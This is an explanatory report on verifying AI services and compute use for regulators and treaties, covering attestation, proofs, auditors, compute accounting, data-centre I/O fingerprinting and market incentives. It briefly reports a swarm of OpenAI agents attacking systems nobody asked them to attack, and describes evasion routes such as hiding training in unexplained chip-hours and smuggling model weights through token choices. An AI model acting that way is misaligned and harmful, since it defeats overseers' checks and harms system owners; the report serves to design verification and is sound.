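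A ban on discrimination raises another problem, because people disagree about what to measure. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 80 in group A would repay it but only 50 in group B would. A lender that approves exactly the people who would repay approves 80% of A and 50% of B. To approve 65% of each group, it would have to refuse 15 people in A who would have repaid and lend to 15 in B who would not.

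A proof could establish any of these figures. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe an existing system that verifies two common measures of fairness without revealing the model or its data. But someone has to decide which measure the law requires, who belongs to which group and whether a legitimate reason justifies any difference between the groups.

A rule such as "take reasonable care" is even harder for a computer to check, because the answer depends on what the company knew, what precautions would have cost and what similar companies did. A court often decides only after someone has been harmed. A regulator could replace the phrase with ten compulsory tests. Compliance would then be easy to check, but a company could pass all ten while ignoring an obvious danger that they didn't cover.

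Even determining which rules apply may require facts from outside the computer. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) proposes programs that would continuously check AI systems against the law and repair any violations. To apply the AI Act, such a program would need information on the system's intended use, how its developer managed the training data and how people supervise it. The same model might be a lightly regulated writing aid at one company and a high-risk hiring tool at another. Marino and Lane note that confirming such information remotely, without direct access to it, is still an open problem.

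### How ready the tools are

Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI models in use, based on documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Fifteen were "currently deployable", which means that at least one major provider already used the underlying technology commercially. The tools that would give a regulator the strongest evidence scored lower:

| Tool | Ansari's rating | What the four companies offered in May 2026 |
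|---|---|---|
| TEE attestation of inference | Near-term, about 2 to 3 years | Secure machines to rent, but no such option in their main AI services |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | Needs research, about 5 to 10 years | Nothing |
| A hardware-backed certificate for each answer | Needs research, about 5 to 10 years | Nothing |
| Signed tool use and reasoning | Deployable | Signatures from Anthropic and Google that outsiders cannot check |
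| Reports of test results | Deployable as descriptions; attested results need research | Unsigned reports |
| Output filters | Deployable | Filters from all four |

One person made these ratings. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed with five and was one step more pessimistic about the other two.

Many of the deployable tools help a provider control its customers, but a regulator needs to control the provider. Ansari judged 13 of the 20 tools adequate against a user with few resources, but none adequate against a provider with the resources of a state. Only TEE attestation, signed tool use and rate limits offered partial protection against such a provider.

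Ansari's evidence about the companies dates from 22 May 2026, and some of it is out of date. According to the paper, researchers had demonstrated zero-knowledge proofs only for small models, but Anthropic's FlashProve has since proved output tokens from a model with 400 billion parameters. No major provider sells such proofs yet, so they still need research. However, the estimate of five to ten years now looks too long.

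Ansari also wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI did not document confidential inference. That was too strong even in May, because Anthropic had published *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, which Jin and colleagues cite, in June 2025. It was a research report, so Ansari was still right that customers could not buy the service from Anthropic. Since then, OpenAI has started testing private inference, and Cohere, which Ansari did not cover, has started selling it. OpenAI's Evals platform, which Ansari counted among the products that report test results, was due to shut down on 30 November.

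### What the law accepts as evidence

The AI Act relies mainly on documents, tests and inspections. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can evaluate the model and demand access to it, including its source code.

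Stricter duties cover high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Providers must ensure that these systems keep automatic logs, allow human oversight and are suitably accurate. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. Most providers of high-risk systems may assess their own compliance.

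None of these duties requires a cryptographic proof or an attestation. The Act's introductory text does mention cryptographic methods, but as a way to show where AI-generated content came from. A provider could add an attestation to its technical documentation, but the authorities would not have to accept it as sufficient.

Duddu and colleagues suggest that hardware evidence could be used under Article 57 of the Act, which has authorities give companies "written proof" of what they did in a regulatory sandbox. An ordinary signed document would satisfy that requirement. The researchers also describe sandboxes as compulsory for companies, but the Act requires member states to provide them and lets companies choose whether to take part.

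The most immediate American commitments are voluntary. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and board scrutiny. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

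On 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force set the first deadlines, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Control standards and board reviews have January deadlines, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). As reported, these commitments do not include cryptographic evidence. The January standards would be a natural place to state whether an auditor may rely on an attestation and what the attestation would have to cover.

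Congress is considering binding rules. Its members had put forward three major proposals by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

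As Transformer describes them, these proposals depend on evaluators and official powers, not cryptographic evidence. A fingerprint would be most useful under the MONITOR Act, because officials who had approved one version could use it to check whether the company was serving that version or a later one they had never seen.

### Auditors inside the company

Two leading companies have already given outside evaluators access. According to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto the evaluators' reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*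 (2026), OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. Unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers, these evaluators have access because the companies agreed to it.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should examine a whole company, not just its products. They want auditors to inspect the insides of models, training methods, the use of computing power and records of important decisions, and to interview staff. An auditor with this access might discover that managers had ignored a warning or that the company's tests had overlooked an obvious danger, neither of which a proof about a customer's request could reveal. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, so they have a stake in the idea.

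Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors still depend heavily on information from the company. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any significant deception. The researchers think the top two levels are not yet feasible, so a company that lied carefully and consistently might still fool its auditors.

| Question | Auditor inside the company | Attestation or proof |
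|---|---|---|
| Did the company test for the right dangers? | Can judge | No evidence |
| Did managers ignore a warning? | May find out from records and interviews | No evidence |
| Is the secret system prompt acceptable? | Can read it | Shows only whether it has changed |
| Which model answered a customer last night? | Depends on the company's records | Can show this for each answer it covers |
| Did the model change after the audit? | May find out at the next review | Shows this at the next check |
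| Can outsiders check the finding? | They have to trust the auditor | Yes, if they trust the mathematics and software, or the chip maker |

The two methods would work better together. Brundage and colleagues warn that companies change their systems so often that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that findings expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Recording the model's fingerprint in the audit report would help, as it would with the shared certificates for bank suppliers.

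### Private prompts and the search for misuse

Private inference can make a regulator's work harder. A TEE that hides a patient's records from the provider would also hide a request for help with a cyberattack. Providers now look for misuse partly by keeping logs. Ansari found that OpenAI normally kept these logs for 30 days and Google for 90. Providers that could not read prompts would lose this source of information.

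Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, argues that preventing misuse does not require giving up privacy. The provider could run a monitoring program inside the TEE that examines every prompt and sends suspicious ones to another private system, which would decide what to do. The TEE could also check that a customer was old enough or had permission to use the service, without linking their identity to their prompts. The same attestation could let the customer confirm that no outsider can read the prompts and let the regulator confirm that the monitoring program examines all of them.

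The difficulty is handling false alarms. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and the monitoring program flags 90% of dangerous prompts and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million prompts, it would flag 900 dangerous ones and 9,990 harmless ones. If staff read every flagged prompt, they would read nearly 10,000 harmless messages from customers. If only another program read them, customers would keep their privacy, but the programs' mistakes might go unnoticed. Staff would also struggle to recognise a new kind of misuse, because they could not read past conversations.

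As a compromise, a regulator could let staff read only the prompts that both programs flagged as dangerous. The service would then be less private than its name suggests, and the provider should tell customers so. Customers could still check in the published code exactly when a person might read their messages, which they cannot do with an ordinary provider.

Gloria Z acknowledges that attested monitoring shares the weaknesses of other TEE systems, such as incomplete measurements and reliance on the chip maker's keys. These risks are more serious when the regulator is checking a government that may be able to pressure a chip maker in its own country. An attestation also covers only one virtual machine. The same computer could start a second, unmonitored one, and the first could not detect it. To rule that out, the regulator would have to account for everything else the provider's chips were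 doing.

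## Can governments check limits on how AI computing power is used?

Governments cannot yet confirm what all the chips in a large AI data centre are doing. A provider could prove that some of them served approved models, but that would not show what the other chips were doing. To find out, inspectors would need further evidence, such as power readings, records of network traffic and interviews with staff. Most of the technical tools for this are still designs or early prototypes.

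### Proposals to slow AI down

Some calls for limits come from the companies that build the strongest models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, urged companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up the development of the next generation of AI since about the summer, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

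Under Amodei's plan, companies would let in outside evaluators, and companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei expected the evaluators, rather than cryptography, to make such commitments verifiable.

When Anthropic published FlashProve on 2 November, it said about pacing only that proofs of inference "could contribute to a toolkit for verifying compliance". If a law barred a company from training a stronger model for six months, the company could use these proofs to show that its chips were busy answering customers with approved models. Constantin linked this use directly to Amodei's call.

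*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) later outlined a law that would include speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems develop their own successors. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise that limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The SAFE AI Act, the draft bill in Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer, but most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

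As described, these proposals limit what models can do or how fast they improve, not how many hours the chips run, so records of computing can give only indirect evidence of compliance. The records might reveal a large training run that a company had not declared, but a company whose researchers found a better training method could improve a model with very little extra computing.

### Accounting for 80% of a data centre

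A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the provider proves enough inference to account for 57.6 million of them, or 80%, the other 14.4 million may have gone on repairs, quiet periods at night or permitted experiments. But if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, that many chip-hours would also be enough for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, twice the level at which the European Union presumes that a model poses a systemic risk.

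The proofs are not wrong, but each one covers a single declared computation. The inspector has to work out the rest by subtraction:

unexplained chip-hours = C − N/r

Here C is the number of chip-hours available, N is the number of tokens the provider has proved it processed, and r is the number of tokens one chip processes in an hour. The inspector can count N exactly but has to estimate C and r. C is uncertain because chips break down or wait for data. r depends on the provider's software, and a provider hiding unapproved work would gain by making its approved work look slower than it is.

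Errors of 10% in both estimates change the result a great deal:

| True situation | Available chip-hours | Chip-hours used for the proved work | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both estimates are correct | 72 million | 57.6 million | 14.4 million (20%) |
| Capacity is 10% higher than estimated and the chips work 10% faster | 79.2 million | 52.4 million | 26.8 million (34%) |
| Capacity is 10% lower than estimated and the chips work 10% slower | 64.8 million | 64 million | 0.8 million (1%) |

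Even if the proved work seemed to fill the whole data centre, a provider could hide 13.7 million chip-hours a month within errors of this size. A slower training run would be even harder to detect. A run of 10²⁵ calculations spread over a year would use less than 1% of this data centre's capacity, so the inspector would need estimates accurate to within 1% to rule it out.

Very large training runs are harder to hide. A run of 10²⁷ calculations would take all 100,000 chips nearly ten months, or four years if the provider used only the unexplained 20%. Accounting for capacity could therefore limit the scale of cheating even when it could not rule it out.

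Proving 80% of the work token by token isn't realistic at present. FlashProve needs at least 70 times as much chip time to prove a text as a server needs to read it, so a data centre that proved everything on its own chips would have less than 2% of their time left for customers. The provider would instead commit to a log of all its requests, and the inspector would ask for proofs of a random sample.

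Even if every sampled entry is valid, the provider could have inflated the total in two ways. It could have run a request once and logged it a thousand times, and every entry would pass. It could also have answered the requests on chips in another building, because a proof of inference does not show which chip ran the model. The inspector would have to look for duplicates and check the location separately.

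### Approved models can do forbidden work

Even if the inspector could account for every chip, and all of them had been running approved models, the company might still have broken a pacing rule. Amodei's main worry is that AI systems are helping to build their successors, and an approved model can do that work. It can write training software, design experiments and produce examples for a new model to learn from, and every token it generates can have a valid proof.

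To find out, the inspector would need to know what the model was asked to do. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for verification between rival states, similarly argues that neither the total computing used in training nor the split between training and inference is enough to check most rules. The design therefore collects evidence about individual pieces of work and uses AI programs to judge those whose purpose is hard to define.

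### Recording everything that goes in and out

Inspectors who cannot monitor every chip in a data centre might still be able to monitor its connections to the outside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that records everything a data centre sends and receives. The device is meant to stop a company from moving a secretly trained model out of the data centre, not to prevent the training itself.

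Equipment on each cable hashes the passing data and sends only the hashes to the inspector, while the company keeps the data. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the company must supply the matching data to a secure computing facility. Computers there rerun the declared work and report whether the results match, without showing the data to the inspector. About 3,000 such checks would very probably expose a company that falsified one record in a thousand.

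A company could try to hide messages in parts of the traffic that the hashes do not cover, such as the timing of data packets or the spare fields in their headers. To prevent this, the device evens out the timing and fills those fields with random numbers. The company and the inspector generate these numbers together, so neither can choose them.

Both sides also need to trust the device. An optical splitter, which contains no computer, copies the light in the cable that carries the hashes. The company can then use its own equipment to check that the inspector is receiving the correct hashes and nothing else.

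Answers to customers are harder to police because a model chooses its words partly at random, and a data centre could hide data in those choices. If it wrote a trillion tokens a day and hid one bit in each, it could send out the weights of a 400-billion-parameter model (about 800 GB at 16 bits per parameter) in less than a week. If the provider and the inspector fixed the random choices with a shared seed, as in the method of Karvonen and colleagues, rerunning the model would expose most of the hidden data.

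Blocking the export of model weights would not stop smaller secrets from getting out. A secret model might discover a better way to train AI, for example, and the instructions could fit on one page. Cankaya and colleagues' system also depends on guards or cameras to ensure nobody carries data out or adds another cable, and it does not cover data centres that the inspector does not know about.

Cankaya and colleagues published a specification, not a working device. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

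### Six kinds of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, sets out the most detailed plan for combining such evidence. It divides the inspector's job into four tasks: confirming that declared models and outputs came from the computations the company described, confirming that they meet the rules, accounting for all use of known data centres, and making sure that no hidden ones exist. FlashProve helps with the first task.

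Baker and colleagues reviewed earlier research, interviewed 18 experts and proposed six largely independent ways to do the job:

| Approach | How it would work | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record traces of their own activity | Rivals may not trust the supplier | Some features are common, but strong versions need research |
| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips | Needs research |
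| Physical sensors | Power meters help estimate total use, and trusted computers rerun some of the declared work | Estimates may be too rough, and cheats may disguise their work | Needs research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Those involved may be few and loyal | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for contradictions | People may lie successfully | Could start soon |
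| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal violations | Other countries cannot easily check the findings | Already in use for other purposes |

A full version of any one approach could in principle verify compliance. If states used the approaches together, a cheater would have to defeat all of them. But Baker and colleagues expect people to find ways around the technical approaches until researchers make substantial progress. Their plan also covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so smaller projects would go unchecked.

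Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware mechanisms and judged that inspectors could already use power consumption as a rough guide. But power alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often it would raise false alarms. Small training runs would also be a tiny share of a large site's power use. Training BLOOM, an open language model, drew about 150 kilowatts on average. A similar run would account for about 0.1% of the power used by the 100,000 chips in the example, if each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts with its cooling and other equipment.

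Programs that also analyze network and chip activity have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. The operators in those tests were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested such programs against operators who were.

A meter inside each chip would give much better figures. Ansari describes a design in which about 10,000 tiny circuits spread across the chip each hold an allowance that falls as the chip works. The circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. The H100 already has counters for its calculations, but they are meant for finding faults, and someone who controls the chip's firmware may be able to interfere with them.

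Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and another four years to get them into enough data centres. That would be far too slow to address Amodei's worry, expressed in September, that a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Ansari concludes more generally that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature.

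Some newer ideas would work with existing chips. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Baker has proposed memory challenges, which test what a machine is storing. For example, an inspector could require a supposedly idle machine to fill its memory with random data, then query the machine to confirm the data is there. This would leave no room for a secret model. Other researchers are extending zero-knowledge proofs to the amount of computing used in training. These proofs would let a company prove the size of a training run it had declared, but not that it had done no others.

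### A regulator at home and a rival abroad

A domestic regulator could start with much simpler evidence. It could demand chip purchase records and electricity bills, inspect the building without warning, question staff under oath and fine a company that lied. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Ansari considers these records usable now, although they do not cover chips a company runs for itself, and customers can split a project among several cloud companies.

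With these powers, a regulator may not need perfect accounting. If a company could not explain how it used 20% of its computing capacity, the regulator could ask for its internal job records and compare them with what the engineers said. It could also accept attestations from a chip maker such as Nvidia, which is subject to the same courts.

Governments have barely begun to check how AI computing power is used. Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on companies' own figures for training computation and had no independent technical way to check them.

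Rival states have no shared court to resolve their doubts. A Chinese inspector would have little reason to trust a report signed by an American chip, and vice versa. Examining the chips would not help much, because researchers have hidden a malicious change in a chip without adding parts or altering its layout. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* notes that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

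The design therefore lets each side use its own computers. Both sides process the same data and compare results. They share only simple optical components, which either side can take apart. The design assumes that a state wants to keep any cheating secret, so random checks could deter cheating without catching every attempt.

False alarms could still ruin an agreement. A record might fail a check because someone cheated, or because of a software bug or a cosmic ray. If inspectors checked two million pieces of work a day and one legitimate piece in a million failed, they would have two possible treaty violations to investigate every day. The two sides would need to agree in advance how to investigate a failure and how much secret information the accused side would have to reveal.

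The design, which nobody has built, also aims to add less than 10% to the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1%, and to be installed in existing data centres within weeks or months. It does not cover secret data centres, which its author considers more a political problem than a technical one. Satellites can detect the heat from a large site, but a state could spread its chips over many small ones, so inspectors would need to track chips from the factory onwards.

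David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that if states agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to switch data centres off and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better verification would let them switch the data centres back on for permitted work. On this view, states would give up less under a treaty, because people could keep using AI during the pause.

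### Surveillance and control

A system that can check every use of AI computing could also become a powerful surveillance tool. Ammann and Dalrymple argue in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* that checks built into hardware can protect privacy and avoid intrusive monitoring. Cankaya and colleagues' design partly supports this argument because its use of hashes would keep the inspector from seeing anyone's prompts.

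But the company must store the prompts and all the other data behind the hashes for as long as the agreement requires, or it cannot answer a challenge. This is incompatible with zero data retention. The clinic firm's discharge notes might remain on the provider's servers for years because of a treaty about AI training, and attackers like those Dragos caught would have far more to steal. If the notes were encrypted, the company would have to keep the keys as well. A treaty could exempt medical services, but then a company could disguise forbidden work as medical traffic.

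Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They are especially cautious about tools that can enforce rules as well as check them. If a chip stops when its allowance runs out, whoever issues the allowances has control over everyone who depends on the chip. A government could use that control to shut down a political opponent's AI service. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action, and that the system should ignore small-scale computing.

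Someone also has to decide which models to approve. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down. A rule that slowed every company equally could help the leader keep its lead, and better proofs would only make that rule easier to enforce.

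## What would make providers offer verification and customers insist on it?

Few customers are likely to insist on verification on their own, because they cannot see the problem it solves and most would not understand the evidence. Web encryption faced a similar difficulty. It spread after browser makers began checking websites on users' behalf and a non-profit gave away the certificates websites needed. Routers, phone makers and large buyers could do something similar for private inference, which adds little to the cost of running a model. Mathematical proofs of every answer are still too expensive for this approach.

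### Who offers it and who buys it

Apple, Google and Meta already run private inference in their own products, according to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. People who use these features get the protection without having to look for it.

OpenAI is trying to sell Private Inference to businesses. On 25 November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a test with a small group of customers. Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026) reports that OpenAI is still adding the protected hardware it would need for a wider release and has given no date for one. OpenAI has not announced a price either, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026).

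| Service | What the customer gets | Availability in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, Google and Meta's private AI clouds | Private inference | Part of the companies' own products |
| OpenAI's Private Inference | Private inference | Small test with business customers |
| Cohere's encrypted Model Vault | Private inference on a separate installation | On sale at no extra charge |
| Phala, NEAR AI and Venice | Private inference, mainly with open models | On sale |
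| Lucid Computing's AI Passport | A signed receipt for the model and machine behind each answer | First commercial contracts |
| Anthropic's FlashProve | A mathematical proof of which model answered | Open-source prototype |

Few customers choose private inference when they have the option. OpenRouter processes about 25 trillion tokens a day, and Miller estimates that providers using TEEs handle 0.5% or less of them, or at most 125 billion. Phala alone handled 0.16% to 0.3% of OpenRouter's total until it lost that traffic in November.

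That share is weak evidence about the rest of the market. It leaves out Apple's and Meta's users, and customers who buy directly from a company such as Cohere. Independent TEE providers also can't offer the leading closed models, because they don't have the weights. Developers who want both privacy and the strongest model have had almost nothing to buy, so the share is low partly because supply is limited.

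### Why honest providers may not get paid for honesty

The economist George Akerlof explained in 1970 how hidden quality can ruin a market. Sellers of used cars know which cars are bad ("lemons") but buyers don't, so buyers offer only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, which lowers the average quality of the cars for sale and the price buyers will offer.

The same could happen to AI services. Suppose that a million tokens from the full model cost a provider $1.00 to produce and are worth $1.30 to a customer. Tokens from a compressed version cost $0.60 and are worth $0.70. If customers can't tell the two apart, the most they will pay depends on how many providers they think are honest:

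| Share of honest providers | Most a customer will pay | Honest provider's profit | Dishonest provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $1.18 | $0.18 | $0.58 |
| 50% | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0.40 |
| 40% | $0.94 | −$0.06 | $0.34 |
| None | $0.70 | Would lose $0.30 | $0.10 |

Below 50%, honest providers lose money and leave the market. Customers then get the compressed model, although they would have paid more than the full model costs to provide.

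Proof could restore the market if it cost less than 30 cents, the difference between the full model's cost and its value. A TEE that added 10% to the cost would leave up to 20 cents for profit. If a proof cost 70 times as much as running the model, proving every answer would add about $70, but proving one randomly chosen answer in 10,000 would add less than a cent.

*The Graded Kilobyte* (2026) describes AI inference as largely a *credence good*, which means that buyers often can't judge its quality even after they receive it. A used-car buyer finds out when the engine fails, but an AI customer may never learn that a piece of code contains a subtle mistake. The paper compares AI services with electricity in 1889, when a meter could measure how much a customer had used, but buyers also needed a trusted institution to vouch for quality. A proof of model identity would only partly vouch for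 quality, since the right model can still give a bad answer.

The market for open models looks most like Akerlof's market for lemons. Many companies host the same weights, and *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) reports that they differ in speed, reliability and answer quality. The more expensive hosts were consistently faster, but two services that advertised the same level of compression could differ sharply in accuracy, so a customer who checked the advertised compression could still choose badly. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) adds that many newer providers are small and have less reputation to lose.

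Reputation is also the main reason to doubt that the whole market will go the same way. Akerlof pointed out that brand names and guarantees can make up for what buyers can't see. If OpenAI or Google saved money by giving worse answers, they would risk losing a great deal of future business. People also keep buying AI services in enormous quantities, so the difficulty of checking quality has not destroyed the market. It may instead push customers towards famous companies and away from cheaper hosts that are just as honest.

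Partial proof can also mislead. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) describes a simulated market in which people chose among AI systems under three levels of disclosure. Good and bad systems cost the same. Some bad systems scored well on accuracy tests but did worse on new cases, so their sellers had an incentive to publish the scores. In the paper's model, only full disclosure solves the problem. A provider could similarly publish proof that it uses the right weights and save money by changing settings the proof doesn't cover.

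### What people would pay for

People say they would pay for privacy, but few have. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants. More than 80% were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on what they typed.

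The survey also included a choice experiment. Each person chose six times between two imaginary plans, which differed at random in price, human review, training and sponsored answers. Zou estimated how much each feature affected the choices and divided that by the effect of one dollar on the price:

| Feature | Average value per month |
|---|---|
| Nobody reviews the conversations | $11.20 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 |
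| No training on the conversations | $2.97 |

On these figures, a $20 plan without human review is as attractive as an $8.80 plan with it. For highly sensitive tasks, the value of avoiding human review rose to $15.24. This is encouraging for private inference, because TEEs are best at keeping people from reading users' data. But the respondents were making hypothetical choices, and people often choose differently when spending their own money.

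The experiment also measured how much respondents valued privacy, not evidence of it, because they just read that a plan had no human review. The value of evidence depends on how much people already doubt the provider's promise. Suppose a user values complete privacy at $11.20 a month and thinks there is a 90% chance that the provider is telling the truth. Removing the remaining doubt is then worth only about $1.12 a month. If the user thinks the chance is 50%, it is worth $5.60. Customers may therefore care a lot about proof from an unknown company but hardly at all about proof from one they trust.

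People also form that trust from experience that doesn't show them how their data is handled. In Zou's survey, 76% of Claude's users ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who knew of it but didn't use it. Either using Claude makes people trust it, or people who trust it are more likely to use it. Neither group could see who was able to read a conversation.

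Explaining the technology seems to help less than engineers might hope. *You do understand that people don't trust technology?* (McCall, Carreira and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 966 Americans, about 7% of whom had heard of TEEs. The survey described a smart home device and a medical study that protected data with a TEE, and tried twelve explanations of what that meant. The best explanations used plain language and described a specific attack that the TEE would prevent.

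These explanations improved understanding but hardly changed whether people wanted to use the technology. Whichever scenario they read, 20% to 22.4% would definitely have used it and about half might have. Participants correctly answered 86.5% of questions about the TEE's strengths and 71.5% of questions about its limits.

An earlier study found that people who understood TEEs were more comfortable sharing data. McCall and colleagues think their results differed partly because they asked about general willingness to share data, while the earlier study asked about specific conditions. In the first of their two surveys, every participant read that a TEE protected the data. The results therefore show that the explanations worked about equally well, but not that people are indifferent to whether a TEE is there.

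Privacy controls can even discourage people from using a service. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), participants were asked about using chatbots for emotional support. They were less willing to use a chatbot that processed data on their own device, or one that let them refuse to have their data used for training, than one that let them delete their data. Some didn't believe that the controls worked as described, and others were reminded that a company profits from what they confide. A badge advertising secure hardware could have the same effect.

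In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), people refused to give a chatbot access to their emails, search history or devices, even in return for a subscription worth $200 a month. They seem to value privacy highly when a company asks them to give it up, yet few pay for more of it. This favours making verification a default, because customers who won't pay to add it may still object if a provider removes it.

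All these studies concern individuals and privacy. None shows what a company would pay, or what anyone would pay to know which model produced a response.

### Pressure from rivals, routers and large buyers

Rivalry has already changed how the leading companies handle business data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic requires business customers to accept 30 days of data retention if they want to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The same day, OpenAI previewed a way to look for misuse without keeping customers' data. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its older safety checks could examine only one interaction at a time under zero data retention. The new check looks for patterns across several interactions.

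Anthropic answered in September with a scheme that stores the data in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's keys. Automatic monitoring sends any warning straight to the customer, so Anthropic's staff don't have to read anything. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic charges nothing for it, although customers pay their cloud company for storage. OpenAI followed in November with a test of private inference.

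Competition could push this further. If the best provider publishes proof, customers may start to wonder about the others. The second-best then gains by publishing too, and so on, until customers assume that any provider that hasn't published has something to hide. But this works only if customers notice who hasn't published and can compare what each company offers. For example, a busy purchasing manager may find claims about customer-held data and private inference equally reassuring, even though the two protect against different things.

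Routers can notice problems with providers on their customers' behalf. Since Dragos's tests, OpenRouter has said that providers will have to meet its rising standards to stay on its platform. Phala's traffic shows how much a small provider could lose if it were removed. A router could go further by listing attested services first, or by sending medical prompts only to those services.

But somebody would also have to check the router, which is not a neutral inspector. It earns money from traffic and attracts customers with a wide choice of cheap providers, so strict rules could lose it business. OpenRouter's new checks do not require attestation.

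App stores could also set conditions. Since November 2025, Apple's rules have required apps to ask permission before sharing personal data with another company's AI. Apple could require attestation too, which its phones already check for Private Cloud Compute. It has announced no such plan, and developers would probably object that the rule favoured Apple's own service.

Large buyers can write the requirement into a contract. A hospital group could refuse to pay for any answer that arrived without a valid attestation, and its software could enforce that automatically. But many banks say they can't even get test results from the big AI companies, so few private customers have that much bargaining power, though governments may. Brundage and colleagues recommend that public bodies require independent audits of leading AI companies when they buy from them, with stricter terms for health and defence.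 A purchasing officer could add attestation to the same clause. A provider that had built attestation for a government would have less reason to withhold it from other customers.

### Insurers, courts, break-ins and laws

An insurer could offer a discount for verification. Suppose a breach at the clinic firm's AI provider would cost the firm $2 million and has a 1% chance of happening each year. Insurance against that risk has to cost at least $20,000 a year. If private inference halved the chance of a breach, the insurer could cut the premium by $10,000, which might pay for the private inference.

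Insurers would struggle to know whether it halves the chance, because they set prices from records of past claims, and private inference has hardly any. The best-known cases so far are the November break-ins at Phala and NEAR AI, which would make a cautious insurer raise the price. Insurers are also asking governments for permission to exclude AI risks from ordinary policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle these requests quickly and to require the AI companies they hire to have explicit cover. Until then, many insurers may prefer to avoid the risk rather than try to measure it.

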